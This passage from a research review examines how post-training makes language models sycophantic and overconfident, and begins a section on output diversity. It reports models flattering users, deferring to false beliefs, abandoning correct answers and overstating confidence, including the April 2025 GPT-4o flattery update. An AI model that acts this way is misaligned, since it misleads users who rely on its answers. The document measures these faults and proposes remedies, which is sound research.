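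If p is the starting share of agreeing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the same result becomes

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

When the starting model almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and modest pressure changes little.

The table applies this to the muscle question with invented rewards. The starting model agrees with the user 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1. In the first case, every correction gets 0. In the second, one correction in ten is clear and tactful enough to get 2, and the rest still get 0.

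| β | Agreement if all corrections earn 0 | Agreement if one correction in ten earns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 29% |
| 3 | 83% | 11% |
| 5 | 97% | 2% |

In the second case, agreement first rises and then falls. At low β, whether it rises or falls depends only on average rewards, and agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.2. As β grows, the exponential weights increasingly favour the best answers, and above about β = 2.2 the excellent corrections outweigh agreement. A few highly rated agreeing answers could have the reverse effect. More optimization pressure therefore doesn't always increase sycophancy, and a starting model that can disagree well is some protection against it.

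### Whether raters reward agreement

The rewards come from raters, so the next step is to find out whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user or answers that correct them. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer.

This gap can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it loses 99% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.1, so the reward slightly favours correction.

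The usual evidence that raters encourage sycophancy comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues, who in 2023 found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. In the human preference data they analysed, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find such answers kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when people rate answers to their own prompts, but they haven't tested this.

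The researchers tested whether existing reward models favour agreement. For each prompt containing a misconception, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with three open reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then generated new answers to each prompt and picked the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers to choose from increased, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from.

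The 30–40% figure is uncertain because different instructions produced the two sets of answers. The agreeing answers may have sounded more encouraging, and the reward models may have scored them higher for their tone rather than for their agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, examined human choices directly and found a weaker preference for agreement. They graded answers in three datasets by how far each agreed with the user. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries. Ties in agreement were the most common result in all three datasets, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right.

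The datasets differed most on false claims about morality and relationships. On these, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but slightly favoured the less agreeable one in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so this fits the suspicion that people favour answers that agree with them. But the datasets also differ in their subjects and instructions.

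Optimization could still magnify this preference. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF. At β = 5, that would rise to 85% if the two answers started out equally likely and differed only in how agreeable they were.

Replacing human raters with a model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the rubric for social harmony, the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained some copies of Llama 3.2 3B with these rubrics and others with rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value.

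After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second, and it was higher in the first group for all 20 values. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values that were likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, inappropriate agreement was higher in the first group for some values and lower for others.

### What each stage of training contributes

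In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether preference training is mostly to blame for sycophancy. They ran the three kinds of test described above on three small open models at every stage of training. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM 3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
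| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sharing the user's opinion | SmolLM 3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Sycophantic personal advice | SmolLM 3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

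Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the increase in sycophantic advice had occurred by the end of SFT. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points for Olmo 3 on opinions, came from verifiable-reward training, which involves no raters.

The table also shows that post-training doesn't increase every form of sycophancy. All three models held on to correct answers more often after post-training, although they became more likely to echo opinions and to give flattering or evasive advice. A base model is likely to abandon an earlier answer when challenged, since in transcripts where one speaker objects, the other often gives way. The base models' scores are also less reliable, because the researchers had to filter out more malformed answers.

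This is good evidence that SFT can establish sycophancy, but weaker evidence about human preferences. The preference pairs for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 came from a large and a small Qwen model, and nobody chose between the answers. Other models that had been through preference training also wrote much of the SFT data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that raters' tastes could have entered the SFT data through those models, and that their results may not apply to larger models.

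They also searched the training data for sycophancy. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated answers agreeing with the user from answers disagreeing. Pushing activations along this direction made two of the models clearly more sycophantic in open-ended answers but had almost no effect on Olmo 3. They then measured how strongly each dataset activated the direction. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were supervised fine-tuning (SFT) datasets, and many of the top datasets involved personas.

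SFT also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. But the number of examples is a poor measure of their influence, because in preference training the model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. The chosen answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones in all three families. This fits Shapira and colleagues' account, even though the effect on behaviour was inconsistent.

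### Making a model warmer

In a *Nature* paper, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a warmer manner alone makes a model less accurate. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer while keeping the same meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five assistants on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

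The researchers compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The originals' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. The warm models made more errors on all four, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medical questions. The increase averaged 7.43 points, but its size varied with what else the user wrote.

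| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, but none of these averages is near 30, and the average for plain questions is below 10. The range therefore can't describe the typical effect, though some models did much worse than average in some conditions.

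By the logic of the basic test, only about 4 of the 11 points are extra sycophancy, because the warm models already made about 7 more errors per hundred questions when the user stated no belief. The other 7 points reflect a general loss of accuracy, which a test that included only wrong beliefs would have counted as deference.

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the loss:

- **General ability:** the warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on school mathematics. The exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.
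- **Length:** the warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
- **Cold training:** the researchers retrained three of the models on replies to the same conversations, rewritten to be direct and unemotional. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, with none of the consistent damage seen after warm training.

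Using a system prompt to tell the original models to be warm had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. The cold and warm replies may also have differed in more than warmth, so comparing them doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of warmth.

The experiment used only SFT, so new ratings can't explain the result. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that kindness and candour often conflict in human conversation, and that models learn to be kind and less candid together. The persona selection view offers a similar explanation, that warm replies are evidence of a character who avoids contradicting people.

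All five original models were already assistants, so the study shows what additional warmth does to an assistant. It can't show how much candour was lost in turning a base model into one. It also doesn't show that every way of training warmth has this effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered this problem in a product with about 500 million weekly users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also did worse, by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

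The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company didn't publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes, so it is unclear how much the new reward contributed.

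The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone than about agreement. OpenAI chose to rely on the test and trial results over the testers' impressions.

The user trial couldn't have been much of a safeguard, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up data as the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model does well on both the trial and the reward.

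By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with personality, reliability or honesty could now block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction, and to consider an opt-in trial phase before some releases.

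### How current models compare

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure how far a model's answer shifts towards the user's view, even if it never fully gives in. They took 349 claims about the world and had models write 32 prompts about each, ranging from sceptical to convinced. They removed prompts that offered new evidence, since changing one's mind in response to evidence is reasonable. Other models then estimated how probable each prompt and each answer made the claim sound. For every claim, they fitted the line

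log-odds in the answer = a + b × log-odds in the prompt

The Pander Score is the average slope b, multiplied by 100. At a score of 0, the user's view has no overall effect on the answer. At a score of 28, an answer that would be 50% when the user sounds undecided would rise to about 65% when the user sounds 90% sure of the claim.

Among the leading models in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about 0 in conversation and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 28. All 18 models tested deferred more when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. This raised the leading models' scores to between 17 and 70, with Fable 5 at 19. The test included only tasks where the truth clearly mattered to the user, so the higher scores don't just reflect models following harmless instructions. A model that corrects a mistaken belief in conversation may still write a plan based on it.

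The ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. Two models wrote the prompts, and every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on one model's conversational prompts than on the other's. A score near zero therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an even wider spread among 14 models, most of them slightly older. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the bottom. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by an average of 7 points. It rose for all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The models also agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for users who welcomed it.

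These differences between models are much larger than most of the changes Yang and colleagues measured during preference training. Developers can evidently produce assistants that rarely give in to users, but we can't tell from either comparison which part of training made the difference.

### Whether users prefer agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity.

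*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared what users liked with how accurate the assistant was. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three system prompts, or none (the default). The "objective" prompt told it to be respectful but to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The other two asked for mild or strong sycophancy. Under repeated pressure on TruthfulQA, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

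About 200 people then discussed contested policies with one of the four versions, and another 198 got feedback from one on emails they had written. Users rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and less trustworthy than the default. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

Users scored the strongly sycophantic version no higher than the default. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small benefit from the extra flattery. The default already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one of the opinion tests, and users may have been content with that much agreement.

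Sycophantic answers that users like in the moment can be bad for them. Naveed and Fain cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people more certain that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. In other work, sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme, and sycophantic help kept people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

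### Reducing sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward. When the user's belief is false, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from every answer that agrees with it:

corrected reward = r − λA, where λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁ / m₀)}

This penalty is just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its starting level. In the muscle example, λ is 1 when all corrections earn 0, which cancels the whole advantage of agreeing. When one correction in ten earns 2, λ is about 0.5 at β = 1 and zero at β = 3, where training already reduces agreement. The penalty stays closer to the result of ordinary RLHF than any other way of preventing an increase.

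Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also derive a single penalty for all false beliefs. They haven't tested their version in training, but Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward can reduce sycophancy when a program picks the best of several answers.

The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a model endorses a belief only by implication. Training may also teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. The developer has to know which beliefs are false, or the penalty will teach the model to dispute true ones. The penalty also only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so if SFT has already made the model sycophantic, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the penalty leaves it at that level.

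Developers can also change the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often raters in preference datasets reward agreement with false claims, then rebalancing the datasets and recruiting more representative raters. Yang and colleagues propose screening data earlier, during pretraining and SFT. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using examples of warm, honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but leave open whether this would keep the model both warm and honest. Maiya and colleagues' work on character is somewhat encouraging, because training Llama to be candid made it less sycophantic.

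Some remedies need no retraining. An assistant with a memory can answer without the user's profile when a question calls for factual correction. Naveed and Fain's objective prompt raised accuracy under pressure by 22 points without changing the model's parameters, so the default version could have kept many of the correct answers it dropped. But users liked the objective version least, and a developer who later trains on their ratings could undo the improvement.

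## Testing whether its confidence matches its accuracy

A user who can't check an answer can use the assistant's confidence to decide how far to rely on it, but only if that confidence reflects how often the assistant is right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it is 80% confident in are right about 80% of the time. Base models are usually well calibrated, but post-training usually makes the probabilities they assign to their answers overconfident. Its effect on the confidence a model states when asked is more mixed.

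### Calibration error

For each answer, a calibration test needs a measure of the model's confidence and a judgment of whether the answer is right. The confidence can be the probability the model assigns to its answer, or a number or phrase it gives when asked how sure it is. Users mostly see neither and rely on hedges in the answer, such as "probably". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that these signals can disagree, so a test has to specify which one it measures.

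The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.20 in the first bin and matches it in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

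A low error doesn't guarantee useful confidence. If the same model assigned 65% to all 200 answers, its error would be zero, because 130 of them are right, but its confidence wouldn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence separates the two no better than guessing.

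### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the problem widely known. It plotted confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but post-training raised its calibration error from 0.007 to 0.074.

Pretraining favours calibration because its loss, like SFT's, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in its data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a base model were miscalibrated in a simple way, rescaling its probabilities would lower the loss, so training tends to remove such errors.

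They also show that calibrated models still make mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because it has too little evidence and spreads its guesses over many dates. An assistant has to depart from the base model's probabilities to say "I don't know" instead, so some departure is desirable.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change in six pairs of open models on MMLU. They ran each post-trained model with and without its chat template to separate the effect of training from the effect of the template.

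| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: assistant with template | ECE: base | ECE: assistant without template | ECE: assistant with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
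| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Adding the template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and calibration error by another 2.7. Gemma 3 4B's final error was about what it would have been if the model had assigned 100% confidence to every answer. Llama 3.1 70B's calibration worsened far less, so the damage depends heavily on the model and how its developer trained it.

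In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) found the same pattern in probabilities but not in stated confidence. They tested three pairs of base model and assistant, again including Llama 3.1 8B, on three multiple-choice tests. The error in the probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, while the error in stated confidence fell in six.

The base models often understated their confidence. On easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 82.2% of the time both before and after post-training, but its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. Its calibration error fell from 33.0 to 8.5 points. Stated confidence rose in every comparison, and whether this helped depended on how confident the base model already was.

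Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, by contrast, found that stated confidence became less accurate in all six models they tested. They asked for the model's confidence in all four options for each question, not only the one it chose. Three of the four are wrong, so a general rise in stated confidence reduces its accuracy more than if they had asked only about the chosen option.

### Confidence in its own answers

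Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed each model a question with one of its four options presented as the answer. One version put the answer in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, and the other put it in the user's message.

Average confidence was 18.1 points higher for the assistant's answers when the models gave a percentage, and 26.8 points higher when they chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high". The gap was 15.8 points with a third method, which measures the probability that the model calls the answer true. GPT-5.2's confidence was also higher for the assistant's answers, by 7.6 to 22.2 points.

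Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's turn.

The researchers suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. That would be reasonable in ordinary use, where a model tends to give the answer it finds most probable, but in the experiment the researchers had supplied the answers, including the wrong ones. They contrast this result with sycophancy, but the user's message presented the answer without endorsing it, so a model could easily show both biases.

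### Where the overconfidence comes from

One proposed cause is that training concentrates probability on a single answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues credit this explanation to Xiao and colleagues, who call the effect "preference collapse". The formula for the optimum shows how this could happen even with a perfect reward.

Suppose a base model can't distinguish between the questions in a group. It gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and these are also the chances that each is right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. At β = 5, training multiplies the odds of the first answer by e^(5 × 0.4), or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 95%, even though it is still right only 70% of the time.

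After this training, an answer drawn at random from the model is right 68% of the time, up from 58%. But the model's probabilities now reflect which answer earns the most reward, and no longer estimate whether an answer is right.

Comparisons between training stages partly support this account. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The version trained with SFT and then DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the SFT-only version were better calibrated. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Olmo 2 7B after successive training stages on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers. Its calibration error rose from 0.163 after SFT to 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after verifiable-reward training.

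Most of Olmo 2's final error was therefore already present after SFT, and preference collapse doesn't explain that part. SFT calibrates a model to its examples, which may come from a writer or model with more knowledge than the model being trained. If the examples always give firm answers, the trained model may learn to answer firmly even when it lacks that knowledge.

The measure may also exaggerate the problem. Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, including those that carry no facts. If nine tokens have a probability of 99% and the one containing the fact has 50%, the average is 94%. A model that has learned fixed phrasing will therefore score as more confident, even if it gives the fact no higher probability.

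Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, also argue that reinforcement learning and DPO cause overconfidence, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. They started with a Qwen3 4B assistant that had already been through reinforcement learning. Its calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.135 after more reinforcement learning, and to 0.117 after DPO. They attribute the drop to higher accuracy. The experiment shows that these methods left much of the overconfidence in place, but it doesn't show that they caused it.

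A second proposed cause is the reward model. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) traces this to human annotators, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Optimization would then exaggerate the preference, as it does with length. But raters can be instructed to do the opposite, as when OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to reward humility. A preference for confident wording also cannot explain the increase in Olmo 2's last stage, where the reward depended on checkable answers.

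In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai and colleagues propose a third cause, which is that most tests give no credit for "I don't know". On nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, it scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, which is better than zero however small p is. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty, and a developer choosing between them by benchmark score will pick the one that guesses.

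The arithmetic is correct, and it gives a good reason for assistants to guess. It doesn't explain why they also overstate their confidence, because a test that grades only the answer gives the same score whether the model calls that answer certain or unlikely. It also doesn't measure how much these scores influence training.

Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, and declining to answer scores 0. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its average score is p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t, so guessing below the threshold no longer raises the model's average score.

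### Whether hedges mean anything

An assistant can sound modest and still be overconfident. The GPT-4 report notes that the model could be confidently wrong and that RLHF could make models hedge excessively on harmless requests. InstructGPT hedged by refusing to predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin, although the result was close to certain.

Hedges are informative only if hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and hedges at random, about 20% of both its hedged and unhedged answers will be wrong. This matters because people are likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note.

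Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to express their confidence by choosing a phrase from a fixed list, and generally found no clear separation between confidence in right and wrong answers. The phrases also changed more than the other confidence measures when the answer moved from the user's turn to the assistant's. These results suggest that an assistant's choice of words is a poor guide to its errors, but the evidence is indirect, because models might hedge more informatively in ordinary answers.

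The models have better information than their wording conveys. Xie and colleagues tested five assistants on seven tasks, measuring confidence as the probability a model gave to its answer, or to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, so right answers usually had higher confidence than wrong ones, though the confidence was often much too high.

### Repairing overconfidence

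The easiest fix follows from the experiment on who gives the answer. A developer can put the assistant's answer in a user message and ask the model how confident it is that the answer is correct. This lowered calibration error on MMLU by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on the method, and required no retraining. The totals of up to 243% show that much overconfidence remains.

Developers can also use the base model's probabilities to estimate confidence. Tan and colleagues gave the assistant's answer to its base model and took the average probability it assigned to the answer's tokens as the confidence. On TriviaQA, this cut the error from 0.173 to 0.031 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.212 to 0.027 for Olmo 2 7B. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, the three assistants tested started with larger errors, between 0.44 and 0.56, and still had errors between 0.23 and 0.32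 afterwards.

To avoid running a second model, they trained a linear map from the assistant's final internal state to the base model's. Training the map required no correct answers, and its average error was 0.186, close to the full base model's 0.164. Its performance barely dropped on new datasets, whereas a standard correction fitted to labelled answers did worse on them, by an average of 0.089.

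If a simple map can recover the signal, post-training can't have erased it. As further evidence, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in base models' activations that controls stated confidence. Pushing along the same direction also changed the confidence of the corresponding assistants in all three model families tested. This shows that the control survives post-training, but not that the assistants still use it accurately.

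The base model can come from a different developer than the assistant. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) rescales an assistant's probabilities to match a base model's on multiple-choice questions where the two agree. Using Google's Gemma 3 12B as the base model, it reduced the calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%.

Supervised training after reinforcement learning is a more lasting fix. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on their seven tasks and on judging its own answers, which cut calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. For mathematics and trivia, they trained it on its own correct answers. This raised its mathematics accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the standard GSM8K solutions instead lowered it to 83.1%.

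The repaired model's confidence was also more useful for deciding when to look up documents. When the model searched only if its confidence was below 70%, it searched on 58% of trivia questions and got 95% of the benefit of always searching. The original model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 100%, so changing the threshold from 10% to 90% barely affected how often it searched. But the researchers tested the repaired model on the same seven tasks they had trained it on, so the repair may not extend to other subjects.

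Finally, developers can reward honest stated confidence directly. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a score that could serve this purpose, though they used it to test models, not to train them. It averages Kalai and colleagues' deduction over every threshold from 0 to 1. For stated confidence s, the result is

score = s if the answer is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong

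A right answer given with 99% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores −3.6. If the model states confidence s in an answer that has probability p of being right, its average score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). The slope of this with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p) / (1 − s), which is zero when s = p, so the model scores best by stating its true chance of being right. More training on this reward should therefore push stated confidence towards accuracy instead of certainty.

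Wu and colleagues tried other fixes on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Asking Llama 3.3 70B for three candidate answers with probabilities raised its score from −2.97 to −0.25. Adjusting five models' confidence to fit a sample of graded answers cut their calibration errors, which had ranged from 61% to 89%, to 6% or less.

However, GPT-4o Mini's score after this adjustment was only 0.001. It answered about 9% of the questions correctly, and a model that assigned 9% confidence to every answer would score about 0.004. The adjustment brought its confidence closer to its accuracy but did little to help a user pick out the right answers.

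### From multiple choice to long answers

Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where the answer and its probability are easy to identify. Tan and colleagues found overconfidence in short written answers on TriviaQA too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were also more confident in their own answers to questions on school mathematics, common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without answer options.

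The size of the error carries over less well from one test to another. Wu and colleagues asked 12 assistants how confident they were in their answers. Calibration error was between 2.6% and 14.2% on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, and between 49% and 84% on SimpleQA, which gives no answer options. GPT-4o's error was 3.5% on MedQA and 70.5% on SimpleQA. The questions differed in difficulty as well as format, so these results don't isolate the effect of removing the options, but they show that a model can be well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and poorly calibrated on another test.

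A single confidence score can't describe a long answer well. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A reader would need to know which claims are doubtful, and a test would need to grade each one. With reasoning models, an overconfident mistake early in the reasoning can also lead to a wrong conclusion that the model states with confidence.

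According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, researchers haven't yet agreed on how to define confidence and correctness for open-ended text. Tan and colleagues didn't test long answers or complex reasoning, so it is unclear whether the base model's probabilities would help with those. For multiple-choice and short-answer tests, developers could report calibration from results they already collect. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

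## Testing how varied its answers remain

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in content. Post-training usually lowers it. This does little harm when a question has one right answer, but a user who wants ideas, stories or jokes gets less to choose from. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that was asked for a joke about coffee in five separate requests. It told the same joke, in which the coffee goes to the police because it got mugged, all five times.

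### Measuring variety

The basic test is to give a model the same prompt many times, measure how much the answers differ, and average the result over many prompts. Answers can differ in wording, meaning or logic, and each needs its own measure.

For wording, researchers count the distinct word sequences across all the answers and divide by the number they would expect in random text of the same length. For meaning, an embedding model turns each answer into a vector e, with similar vectors for answers that mean similar things. The score is

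meaning diversity = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of answers

This is 0 when all the answers mean the same and close to 1 when they have nothing in common. For logic, a classifier estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another:

logical diversity = 1 − average of [P(implies) − P(contradicts)]

A score of 0 means the answers all imply one another, and a score of 1 means they are logically independent. A score above 1 means they contradict each other more than they agree.

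The Vendi score converts similarities in meaning into an effective number of distinct answers. Researchers put the similarities between K answers into a K × K matrix, divide it by K and find its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. Then

effective number = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. If twelve are copies of one answer and four are copies of an unrelated one, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is 1.75. Sixteen answers that all differ slightly, with a similarity of 0.88 between every pair, score about 1.9. A score near 2 can therefore come from two distinct answers or from many slightly different ones.

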